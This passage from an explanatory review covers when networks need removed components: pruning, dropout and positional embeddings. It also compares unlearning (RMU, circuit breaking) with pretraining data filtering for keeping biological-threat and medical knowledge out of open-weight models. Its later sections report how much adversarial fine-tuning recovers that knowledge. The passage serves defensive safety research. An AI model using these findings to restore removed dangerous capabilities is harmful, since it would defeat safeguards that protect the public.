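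Training seems to regulate the overall size of the token's numbers, whichever channels make it up. The researchers enlarged either the massive activation alone or the 16 largest channels together, choosing the amounts so that the token's overall size rose equally. Training removed 73% of the excess in one case and 71% in the other. An earlier comparison had suggested a mechanism that protected one particular channel, because a randomly chosen channel responded less, but the random channel was also much smaller.

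The channels also act as partial backups for one another. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, ablating any one of the three main channels lowered the share of attention on the sink by at most 1.5 percentage points. Ablating all three lowered it by 8 points, about three times the sum of the separate effects. Three training runs of this model that differed only in random seed had no main channels in common.

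McClendon and colleagues conclude that suppressing individual channels may leave the sink intact, because it can form again on other channels. The differences between training runs make this plausible, but they do not show that the sink would move if a model's usual channels were blocked. The researchers did not test this, and their rebuilding experiment left the original channel available.

The same risk applies to a dangerous capability. A developer might delete the weights that carry it and then continue training on data that still rewards it. Unless something else makes the capability unnecessary or unavailable, training could restore it in the old place or a new one.

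### Positional embeddings that help only at first

Some parts show the opposite pattern from Tian's long-range blocks: a network does worse if it never has them, but can lose them later with little harm. Positional embeddings, which give a transformer each token's position in the text, appear to be one example. In the common rotary version, each head rotates its representation of a token by angles proportional to the token's position, so the result of comparing two tokens depends on the distance between them.

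A transformer language model can, in principle, work out every token's position without positional embeddings. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first attends to one token, the second to two, and so on. But models trained without these embeddings tend to perform worse. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, looked for the reason in the early stages of training.

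When a text repeats the same token, a head without positional embeddings averages identical numbers at every position, so it produces the same output everywhere. Changing where the head attends would not alter that output, so the gradient with respect to its attention is zero and gradient descent cannot improve it. With rotary embeddings, a head can attend differently to near and distant tokens even in this text.

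Ordinary text is less extreme, but at the start of training the representations of different tokens are all small random numbers and therefore nearly alike. Gelberg and colleagues proved that if these representations differ by at most a small amount ε, an attention head's bias toward particular positions is at most a constant times ε. The gradients that would strengthen this bias have a similar limit. Models without positional embeddings can still learn to use position, but they begin slowly. Consistent with this, the gradients measured at the start of training were much smaller without the embeddings, especially in deeper layers.

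The researchers then compared three models, each trained for 16,000 steps, or 16 billion tokens. One had positional embeddings throughout, another never had them, and the third had them for 14,000 steps and then trained without them for the last 2,000. By the end, the third model matched the loss of the model that kept its embeddings and did better than the model that never had them. The model that never had them might have caught up with more training, since the theory concerns only how fast it learns, not what it can eventually learn.

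Gelberg and colleagues wanted to remove the embeddings because the rotations reach unfamiliar values in texts longer than those in training, which makes such texts hard for a model to handle. Once the embeddings were removed, models could find information in texts twice as long as any they had trained on. The method also worked on existing models with up to 7 billion weights.

Like Keskin's direct path, positional embeddings seem to matter more for learning than for the finished network. But the language models needed some retraining after the removal, so they had still been using the embeddings.

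### Suppressing attention to grammar

Researchers can't leave a mechanism out of a network's design if it arises during training, but they can discourage it through the loss. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* with BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. One might attend from a noun to the adjective that describes it, and another from a verb to its object.

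These heads appear suddenly around 20,000 steps into training, when the model's attention begins to follow grammatical links and its loss drops steeply. Soon afterwards, the model gets much better at choosing the grammatical sentence from two that differ slightly. This order suggests that the attention pattern makes the grammatical ability possible, but the pattern could also be a side effect of learning something else.

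Earlier researchers had removed such heads from trained models and found that this harmed the models more than removing other heads did. As Chen and colleagues point out, that does not show that the model needed the heads to learn grammar. The heads might have become useful early in training and later stopped being useful, while the rest of the network became so entangled with them that removing them still disrupted it.

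To test this, the researchers marked the grammatical links in the training text with an automatic parser and added a term to the loss:

total loss = word-prediction loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

If λ is positive, the model pays a penalty for attending along grammatical links. If λ is negative, it gets a reward, and if λ is zero, training is normal. Chen and colleagues trained three models for each setting. After 100,000 steps, the averages were as follows:

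| Attention to grammatical links | Word-prediction loss | Language-understanding score | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the mechanism throughout training made the model worse on every measure. Chen and colleagues conclude that this kind of attention is necessary for complex grammatical abilities. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a fall in accuracy from 74% to 67%, when guessing would give 50%. As they acknowledge, the model evidently learned a good deal of grammar in some other way. The penalty also discouraged heads from attending to words that are often useful for reasons besides grammar, and losing access to those words may have caused some of the damage.

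Encouraging the mechanism did harm too. It helped the model at first but later led to a much higher loss, with no gain in grammar. This suggests that attention to grammar competes with other useful strategies. When the researchers suppressed the mechanism, the model's loss began to fall steeply at around 6,000 steps, well before the usual drop. They think the model was learning to use the sentence as a whole and relying less on how close the words were to one another.

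Brief suppression at the start might then give the other strategy time to develop before the model comes to rely mainly on grammar. The model suppressed for 3,000 steps ended up with a slightly lower loss than the normal one. But the researchers chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest test loss among the periods they tried, which probably exaggerates the benefit. The advantage was also no longer significant after longer training.

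The length of the suppression had a clearer effect on the mechanism itself. After a brief suppression, attention to grammar appeared sooner and more strongly than in normal training. After a longer one, it appeared late and weakly, and if the suppression lasted long enough, the sudden rise never happened, even after the penalty was removed. The models performed worst when the penalty ended while they were still learning the other strategy.

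This looks like a critical period, perhaps because the other strategy had already removed much of the error, as in the two-path network. A higher learning rate might still have revived the suppressed mechanism, as in Pawlak's image networks.

A developer trying to keep a mechanism out of a model may be able to stop it from developing by suppressing it until the model has established another solution. If the suppression ends too early, the mechanism may return stronger than before. In BERT, the longer suppression also made the model worse at its task, because nothing it learned instead fully made up for the lost attention to grammar.

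## Pruning and dropout

Engineers have deleted weights from neural networks for more than 30 years, mostly to reduce the memory and computation the networks need. Because they have done this before, during and after training, their results also help explain when a network needs the parts that were removed.

### How magnitude pruning works

The simplest method, magnitude pruning, treats the weights closest to zero as the least useful. If a layer has the weights 0.9, −0.5, 0.1 and −0.02, pruning half of them removes 0.1 and −0.02. Engineers usually train a network, delete its smallest weights, and fine-tune the rest to regain lost accuracy. A mask of ones and zeros holds the deleted weights at zero during fine-tuning.

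Pruning during training works the same way but starts before the network has finished learning, often removing a few weights at a time. Pruning before training is harder because the starting weights are random, so their sizes are a poor guide to which ones the network will need.

Engineers can also remove larger parts, such as the filters in an image network. Each filter scans the image for a pattern and outputs the result as a channel. Deleting a filter removes all its weights and leaves an ordinary network with narrower layers. Deleting single weights usually reduces accuracy less, but the scattered gaps it leaves save little time on standard hardware.

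A weight's size is only a rough guide to its importance. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, switched off the weights of trained networks one at a time and ranked them by the effect on accuracy. At most about a quarter of the largest 10% of weights were also among the 10% with the greatest effect, compared with the tenth expected by chance. They then deleted groups of large weights and retrained the rest. Two of the networks never recovered from losing a narrow band around the largest 0.1%, but they recovered almost fully from losing other small groups within the top 10%. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers did not measure how much the results vary between runs.

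### Winning tickets

Until 2018, most researchers thought that a pruned network could perform well but could not have learned well from scratch. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found pruned networks that could, using this procedure:

1. Give a network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
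4. Return the surviving weights to their starting values and repeat from step 2.

Seven rounds leave about 21% of the weights, since 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21. A small network for recognising handwritten digits, pruned to this size, learned faster than the full network and was slightly more accurate. When Frankle and Carbin gave the same connections new random starting weights, the pruned network took 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest loss on held-out images and was half a percentage point less accurate at that point.

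"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" calls the small networks that trained successfully "winning tickets", because their connections happened to start with weights that suited learning. The paper also conjectures that large networks are easier to train because they contain more possible tickets, but it does not test this.

Later that year, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, found that a pruned network often did not need lucky starting weights. They took architectures produced by various pruning methods and trained them from new random weights, using no more computation than training the large network had taken. The table compares the accuracy of some of these networks with that of pruned networks that kept their trained weights and were fine-tuned. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet is a much larger and harder set.

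| Network and images | Removed | Fine-tuned | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | Channels | 72.29% | 72.91% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 80% of single weights | 93.52% | 93.64% |
| PreResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 95% of single weights | 92.35% | 91.55% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 60% of single weights | 76.09% | 74.91% |

Networks with whole channels removed performed about as well when trained from scratch as when fine-tuned, or better. The same was true of most networks with individual weights removed on the smaller image datasets, but fine-tuning was usually better on ImageNet and sometimes better when very few weights remained.

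### How both findings can hold

Part of the explanation is whether the researchers removed whole channels or single weights. In many of the channel experiments, they decided beforehand how many channels each layer would lose. The resulting architecture is the same whichever channels they remove, so its shape contains no information from the large network's training. When a method deletes single weights, the positions of the remaining weights depend on what the large network learned, and the resulting sparse network can be hard to train from random weights.

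The amount removed also matters. Frankle and Carbin confirmed that VGG-19 could lose up to 80% of its weights and still learn from random starting weights. Beyond that point, the original starting weights made a large difference, and the network could still learn from them after losing up to 98.5% of its weights.

The learning rate explains some of the remaining disagreement. Liu and colleagues pruned single weights from a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. With 80% of the weights removed and a learning rate of 0.01, the network reached 90.9% accuracy from its original starting weights and 89.7% from new random ones. At a rate of 0.1, both versions did better, reaching 91.8% and 91.7%, and the original weights no longer helped. When the researchers removed channels instead of single weights, the original starting weights gave no advantage at either rate.

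Both sets of experiments therefore suggest that a network can learn a task without most of its weights. But finding a winning ticket requires training the full network first, so the ticket's success does not mean that anyone could have identified the unnecessary weights before training.

### What deleted weights contribute early in training

Winning tickets were harder to find in larger networks. When researchers pruned a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, reset the surviving weights to their starting values and retrained it, the pruned network was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the full one. It was almost as accurate when retrained from new random weights instead.

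Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, solved this by returning the surviving weights to their values from slightly after the start of training. A ResNet-50 with 80% of its weights removed matched the full network when the remaining weights started from their values at epoch 6 of 90. The deleted weights were therefore useful for the first 7% of training but unnecessary afterwards. Similarly, a language model can lose its positional embeddings late in training, but it learns more slowly if it never has them.

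The same group investigated why in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They made two copies of a partly trained network, trained each on the same images in a different order, then tested blends of the two sets of final weights. If every blend is about as accurate as the copies, the order of the images no longer has much effect on where training ends up. The full ResNet-50 reached this stage about 20% of the way through training, and a smaller network reached it after 3%. Heavily pruned networks matched the full network's accuracy only if they started from a stage where they also passed this test.

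The deleted weights may not have contributed anything specific to the task. In smaller networks, raising the learning rate gradually at the start also made it possible to find winning tickets without using weights from later in training. Frankle and colleagues suspected that sparse networks are especially sensitive to noise early in training. If so, the extra weights may mainly keep training stable during the first large updates.

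### Why late pruning can look worse than it is

In *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023) varied when they pruned a network. They trained a ResNet-34 on 100 of ImageNet's classes for 120 epochs and removed 95% of the filters in selected layers at different points in training, keeping the same learning-rate schedule. A network with the pruned architecture trained from scratch reached 76.7% accuracy.

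| Epoch of pruning | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| 15 | 77.4% |
| 30 | 77.6% |
| 45 | 76.2% |
| 60 | 70.5% |
| 75 | 65.0% |
| 90 | 29.9% |

Part of the apparent damage from late pruning comes from having less time to recover and a lower learning rate. Networks pruned after epoch 90 had only 30 epochs left, at a learning rate of 0.0001. Raising the rate to 0.01 brought accuracy to 75.2%, and keeping the low rate but training for 1,485 extra epochs brought it to 78.2%. The network could still learn the task without the pruned filters, just as Pawlak's blurred-image networks could still learn fine detail once the learning rate was high enough.

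The same problem affects Liu and colleagues' comparison. In one of their main channel-pruning experiments on ImageNet, they fine-tuned for 20 epochs at a fixed learning rate of 0.001. Wang and colleagues removed half of the filters at epoch 30 and used a higher learning rate, and the pruned network reached 85.5% accuracy, compared with 82.9% from scratch. Even with equal computation it reached 84.9%. But with 95% of the filters removed and equal computation, training from scratch did better, at 76.7% compared with 75.8%.

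Other work also favours keeping the trained weights. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) found that fine-tuning was better than training from scratch once the learning rate was suitable. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) found that fine-tuning was better in general, and clearly better on ImageNet. These results don't show that the deleted channels are essential for learning. The network trained with half of its filters missing was only 1.7 points less accurate than the unpruned one, and Wang and colleagues did not search for a better learning rate for it. Inherited weights mostly give the pruned network a head start, as they do for the two-path network after it loses path *a*.

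### Pruning language models as they learn

Repeated rounds of training and pruning would be very expensive for a large language model, so Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, looked for a way to prune one within a single pretraining run. They first trained the model with all its weights. Then, every 100 steps, they deleted the smallest remaining weights, a fixed share at a time, until the model reached the intended size. They kept training it for the rest of the run so that its performance could recover.

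Researchers compared 80 pruning schedules for different final sizes and lengths of training. Pruning from 25% to 75% of the way through the training computation gave the lowest loss or came within 0.01 of it. Starting immediately was usually worse. Starting halfway through was also usually worse, especially when most of the weights were removed, because the model had too little time to recover.

To predict the final loss, Jin and colleagues adapted the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used formula for the loss of an ordinary language model:

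loss = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and researchers fit the other terms to experimental results. For a model that shrinks, Jin and colleagues replaced *N* with its average over pretraining. If a model has 1 billion weights for the first half of its steps and 0.5 billion for the second, the average is:

½ × 1 billion + ½ × 0.5 billion = 0.75 billion

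The formula then predicts the same loss as for an ordinary model that has 0.75 billion weights throughout training and is trained on the same number of tokens. The pruned model ends up with 0.5 billion weights, a third fewer than the ordinary model.

Over 30 training runs of models that started with 58 million to 468 million weights, the predictions were off by an average of 0.016. The researchers also pruned a model from 1.14 billion weights to about half that and compared it with an ordinary model of the same average size. On held-out text, where lower scores are better, the pruned model scored 2.44 and the ordinary one 2.46. Their average accuracies on reasoning and language tests were 42.42% and 42.45%.

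A weight that is present for half of training and then removed counts about half as much towards the final loss as one that is present throughout. Ablating the finished model could not detect this contribution, because the weight is already gone.

The average number of weights cannot fully determine the loss, however. Jin and colleagues fitted the formula to runs with well-chosen schedules, and their own comparisons show that a poor schedule raises the loss. They also did not test growing models, though a model that grew from 0.5 billion to 1 billion weights would have the same average as the model in the example. The savings are theoretical for now, because their software set deleted weights to zero but still did the calculations for them.

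### Pruning a finished language model at once

Most developers who prune a large language model start from one that has already finished training. One-shot pruning makes all the deletions together and can skip retraining, which makes it a large-scale form of ablation. Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, applied it to ten models with 1.3 billion to 30 billion weights. They summarised the results with this formula, where *r* is the fraction removed:

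score after pruning = original score × *P* × (1 − *r*)ᵅ

*P* and α are fitted numbers, and a larger α means a faster decline. The formula predicts that a model with half of it removed keeps 82% of its original score on reasoning tests but only 27% on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage. The models collapsed on every kind of task once more than 70% to 80% was removed.

Sengupta and colleagues conclude that pruning hurts the retrieval of information more than reasoning, but much of this difference may come from the format of the tests. The reasoning tests were multiple choice, so a model that had lost everything would still get many answers right by guessing, while CoQA requires answers in the model's own words. Their results for GPT-OSS-20B support this explanation. Its score on CoQA collapsed suddenly, while its score on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice question-answering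 test, declined gradually.

Pruning also lowered scores more when it removed larger parts. Averaged over all the tasks, the fitted formulas predict that after losing half its weights, a model keeps 88% of its original score if pruning removes single weights, 63% if it narrows every layer, and 49% if it removes whole layers, though the formula fits the removal of layers poorly.

Fine-tuning on a small collection of Wikipedia text undid some of the harm, lowering the α for language modelling from 0.73 to 0.47. This fits the results of Jin and colleagues, whose models could adjust after each deletion, although the two studies used different measures, so their scores are not directly comparable.

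### How dropout works

Pruning removes parts permanently, whereas dropout switches off different units at each training step and then restores them. While some units are off, training scales up the output of the others to compensate. All the units are on in the finished network.

The two-path network, in which any weights that add up to 1 solve the task, illustrates why dropout discourages units from relying on particular partners. Suppose that dropout switches off each path with a probability of one half and doubles the output of any path that stays on. With an input of 1, averaging the loss over the four possible cases gives:

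average loss = ½[(1 − *a* − *b*)² + *a*² + *b*²]

| *a* | *b* | Loss without dropout | Average loss with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | 0 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the first row, path *b* only cancels the excess from path *a*, so the output is badly wrong whenever one of them is missing. Without dropout, the loss does not penalise this arrangement. Dropout penalises it heavily and favours an equal split, in which either path alone gives the right answer when its output is doubled. This equal split is the opposite of the "winner-takes-all" outcome in deep linear networks.

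Sharing the task in this way makes the complete network less accurate. The average loss is lowest when both weights are ⅓, and the network then outputs only two-thirds of the right answer. In practice, researchers accept some interference with learning because dropout makes a network less likely to memorise its training examples.

A network trained with dropout learns to cope with the brief loss of any unit, but each unit returns and keeps learning. After permanent removal, the rest of the network can reorganise around one particular gap. These adjustments can have opposite effects on how well the network withstands later damage. Dropout encourages spare capacity, while the networks that Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith damaged before training were more vulnerable to further damage. Networks trained with dropout can still be pruned. Frankle and Carbin found winning tickets in such networks, and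 pruning made the networks more accurate.

### Language models without dropout

Dropout originally switched off half of the units at each training step. BERT and GPT-2 used a rate of 10%, and developers of recent large models have mostly abandoned dropout. They usually train on each text only once, so the model has little opportunity to memorise it.

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested whether dropout still helps when a language model is pretrained for a single epoch, in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*. They trained BERT and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights, at different dropout rates. The models trained without dropout had a lower loss on held-out text. Without it, the Pythia models were also better at choosing the grammatical sentence from pairs covering 67 features of English, and BERT was better at answering questions after fine-tuning.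 In the larger Pythia model, a dropout rate of 15% did less harm than 30%.

Models trained with dropout for only the first 35% of training also did worse than models trained without it. This resembles a critical period, but the experiment did not test the same amount of dropout later in training, so it cannot show that the early timing caused the difference.

The researchers then used two editing methods to try to replace facts in BERT with false ones, and tested each replacement on phrasings they had not used for the edit. MEND trains a small extra network to turn an ordinary fine-tuning update into a change to the model's weights that affects only one fact. MEND succeeded more often on the model trained without dropout, once that model had trained for long enough. ReFT leaves the weights fixed and learns a correction to the model's activations, and with this method dropout made no significant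 difference.

### Whether dropout copies knowledge

Liu, Bauer and Manning suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact. If so, an edit to one copy would leave others that still produce the old answer. The idea is plausible because dropout may switch off the other units a unit works with at any training step, so each unit has to be useful without them.

The editing results are only indirect evidence of the copies, because the researchers did not look for them. The models trained with dropout were also worse in general, which may have made them harder to edit. The ReFT result is at most weak evidence against copies, because a correction to the activations could override several of them at once after they have added their outputs to the residual stream.

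Knowledge could also be spread across parts of a network without being copied. Removing the suspected copies separately and then together, as in the eye-movement studies, could help distinguish spreading from copying. If each part holds only a piece of the fact, removing either one alone should weaken the answer. Researchers could run this test on two models that differ only in dropout, then remove the same facts from both and compare how much retraining it takes to restore them.

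If the suggestion is right, training that helps a network tolerate lost parts also makes its knowledge harder to remove, because deleting the most obvious copy leaves others that fine-tuning can build on. Avoiding dropout would not guarantee clean removal, because the Hydra effect appeared in a model trained without it. A developer who wants to remove knowledge later may have to control where the network stores it during training, for example by directing it into a module designed to be removed.

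## Preventing a capability compared with removing it later

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and keep training the model, and the developer can't recall the copies. To keep a dangerous capability out of such an open-weight model, the developer needs a method that withstands fine-tuning by people who want the capability back. The developer can filter the pretraining data so that the model never acquires the capability, or use unlearning on the finished model. Several research groups have tested how well each method withstands fine-tuning.

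These experiments remove training text or a capability, not a component, so they only partly resemble ablation and training without a component. Filtering is like training without a component because the network learns everything else with something missing from the start. But a filtered network still has all its weights and can learn the subject later if someone supplies the text. Unlearning is like ablation because it changes a network that has already learned, and it may leave much of the target knowledge in place. Unlike ablation, it changes the weights through further training.

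### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which researchers often use as a baseline for new methods. The benchmark's biology section, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself.

RMU needs some text from the target domain, some from the retained domain, and a frozen copy of the original model. It then works as follows:

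1. Choose a random direction in activation space and keep it fixed.
2. Run the model on target text and measure how far the activations in a middle layer are from a large vector in that direction.
3. Run it on retained text and measure how far the same layer's activations have moved from those of the frozen copy.
4. Use gradient descent to reduce both distances, changing only the MLP weights in that layer and the two before it.

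As a loss, this is:

loss = |activations on target text − *c* × random vector|² + *α* × |activations on retained text − original activations|²

*c* sets the size of the random vector, and *α* sets how strongly the method protects retained knowledge. After RMU, the later layers receive much the same meaningless signal whatever the target text is about, so the model predicts that text very badly. But RMU doesn't change the weights in those later layers. If they hold some of the target knowledge, fine-tuning may be able to recover it just by stopping the altered layers from producing the meaningless signal.

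RMU can lower scores on WMDP-Bio without greatly lowering them on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. However, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) points out that the changed weights are hard to interpret, so a developer can't easily tell from them what the model has lost.

### Filtering documents and filtering tokens

In document filtering, a classifier scores every document in the pretraining data, and the developer removes those above a threshold. Researchers at Anthropic used this method to remove text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Filtering cut the model's advantage over guessing by a third, with no significant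 loss on tests of harmless abilities. However, the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with, and the researchers left testing resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

They also found that a classifier's test score can be a poor guide to how well it filters. A large language model that followed written instructions sorted artificial documents better than their other classifiers. But when they added it as a second check on a smaller classifier's decisions, the pretrained model's harmful knowledge rose slightly, perhaps because real pretraining documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

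Document filtering also works poorly on text that mixes subjects. Rathi and Radford, who removed medicine while trying to keep biology, found that only about 23% of the documents in their pretraining data contained no medical tokens. In the documents that their classifier labelled medical, only about half of the tokens were medical. Removing whole documents therefore discards a lot of harmless text and still leaves medical passages in other documents.

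Token filtering instead scores each token. One version, loss masking, lets the model process the medical tokens but does not train it to predict them. The other, removal, also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never receives them. The classifier combines two small language models, one processing text forwards and the other backwards, to tell whether a word such as "virus" refers to medicine or computing. Rathi and Radford compared filters that did equal damage to medical knowledge and found that token filtering did less damage to knowledge of biology.

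### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the largest of these experiments on resistance to fine-tuning. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. The strictest version of their filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, or about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed such documents in the last stage of training and put some back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

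Always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy on WMDP-Bio, so a model can score well without knowing any biology. To address this, the researchers dropped questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version of the test in which the model scored each answer separately, so it couldn't compare the choices.

They then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, more than ten times that of models with safeguards added after training. The main safeguard in the comparison was circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful text no longer resembles what it was before.

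Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores on biological threats. This result is expected if those models never learned the material.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered well. Models with circuit breaking often failed even though the abstract contained the answer, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts.

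O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The researchers think good training text may be harder to obtain than computing power, because creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. The difficulty of obtaining text would offer less protection for a subject that public sources cover well.

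### How little a filtered model learns

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights to see how the effect of filtering changes with model size. For each filtered model, they estimated how much training computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly on medical text. At the largest size, the unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 as much as the model trained with token removal, and about 1/30 as much as the model trained with document filtering.

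These fractions can be converted to model sizes, because computation grows roughly with the square of model size when the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of weights. An unfiltered model that matched the 1.8-billion-weight token-removal model on medicine would have about 20 million weights, and one that matched the document-filtering model would have about 330 million.

The effect also appears in the larger models' answers to medical questions. They scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one token-filtered model's answer to how adults get botulism was bullying, peer pressure and social media.

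The factor of 7,000 measures how much filtering slowed learning during pretraining. Rathi and Radford measured relearning separately, by fine-tuning the models on medical papers until they matched an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion weights, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many. Token removal therefore took about nine times as many tokens to undo as document filtering, although its effect on pretraining had been more than 200 times as large.

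RMU had looked more effective before fine-tuning because its loss on medical text was about three times the token-removal model's, but that loss fell steeply within a few steps. In the genome networks, too, removing a part after training did more immediate damage than training without it. Neither result means that removal after training is more thorough.

One objection to filtering is that a model that has never encountered a dangerous subject may fail to recognise the requests it should refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-removal model refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. The objection therefore seems to apply more to document filtering than to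 token removal, at least in this test.

### Training against the removed text

Filtering leaves the developer with a collection of unwanted documents. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used some of them to train the model to predict medical text badly. They trained models of up to about 1 billion weights, first removing the most medical documents until these made up 20% of the tokens. They then interrupted ordinary pretraining every 50 steps for one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text. Gradient ascent reverses the sign in the usual update:

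new weight = old weight + step size × slope

This raises the loss on the medical text, while the pretraining steps in between maintain the model's other abilities. The extra steps add about 2% to the computation.

Glarou and Jaggi compared this suppression during training with document filtering alone, token filtering, and RMU applied to the document-filtered model. They fine-tuned each model on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, and chose the learning rate that worked best for the attacker. The table shows how many million tokens each model needed to match the PubMed loss of an unfiltered model of the same size.

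| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, relearning took about 20 times as much effort with suppression as with filtering alone. Suppression had little effect on general text and did less damage to biology than token filtering or RMU. Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression and stronger token filtering at that size to keep general performance comparable, so the last row does not cleanly continue the trend.

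The most direct evidence on timing comes from applying gradient ascent to the same documents after pretraining instead of during it. In the 521-million-weight model, relearning then took only 1.06 times as much training as it did after filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times when the ascent took place during pretraining. Both versions had a similar effect on general text, so greater damage to general ability does not explain the difference.

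The two approaches differed in more than timing. During pretraining, each ascent step was followed by 50 ordinary training steps, which could restore the model's other abilities. After pretraining, Glarou and Jaggi instead protected those abilities by keeping the model's predictions on general text close to its original ones. They did not try alternating ascent with billions of tokens of ordinary training after pretraining. The advantage could therefore come from the long alternation as well as from starting before the model has finished learning.

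A high loss before fine-tuning is not enough to make relearning slow. Training software usually bases each update partly on a running record of earlier slopes, and Glarou and Jaggi kept separate records for pretraining and suppression. When they tested a shared record on the smallest model, its medical loss was 10.99 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.47 above it with separate records. Yet relearning took 1.62 times as much training with the shared record as it did after filtering alone, and 1.66 times as much with separate records. Nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

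Teaching the model what to predict instead seems to help less than gradient ascent. Glarou and Jaggi tried six other ways of suppressing medical text, including training the model to imitate a weaker model's predictions, and none did as well at making relearning harder while keeping general loss low. O'Brien and colleagues had tried mixing false biology into training. This seemed to slow relearning slightly, but it often raised the filtered models' scores on questions about biological threats.

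Even after the 20-fold increase, the barrier is low, because the 2.09 million tokens are only 0.01% of the model's pretraining text. None of the methods withstood all the attacks that Glarou and Jaggi tried. They pretrained each model only once and studied only medicine. They also did not compare their method with selective gradient masking, which directs a capability into weights that a developer can later delete.

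A model could reach the target loss without relearning medicine. When the 521-million-weight model with filtering alone reached the unfiltered model's PubMed loss, it was no better at medical questions than before fine-tuning. It may have learned the style and common vocabulary of medical papers without learning many facts. In a longer attack, the suppressed model stayed worse at medical questions than the model with filtering alone, but by the end it had lost its advantage over token filtering.

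### Why relearning costs from different studies don't match

O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood 305 million tokens of fine-tuning and Glarou and Jaggi's withstood 2 million, but these figures come from different tests, so they don't show that the former are about 150 times as resistant. O'Brien and colleagues measured accuracy on questions during an attack of fixed length, while Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until loss on medical papers reached a certain level. As the results on medical questions show, a model can reach that level of loss and still answer questions badly.

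The level a filtered model must reach to catch up also depends on the unfiltered model. A small model trained on little text doesn't know much medicine even without filtering, so a filtered version has less to learn to match it. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model had nearly seven times as many weights as Glarou and Jaggi's largest and had trained on more than 25 times as many tokens.

The attacker's choice of learning rate and optimiser can also change the result. O'Brien and colleagues used one learning rate, whereas Rathi and Radford searched for the most effective one, as did Glarou and Jaggi. For a 113-million-weight model with filtering alone, relearning took 0.13 million tokens when Glarou and Jaggi used the Muon optimiser for both pretraining and the attack, and 0.27 million when they used AdamW instead.

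Counting training steps doesn't solve the problem, because the amount of text in a step can vary. Shilov and colleagues' unlearned model recovered in 50 steps and Glarou and Jaggi's largest suppressed model in about 51, but the first attack used 13 million tokens of biology and the second used 2.09 million tokens of medicine.

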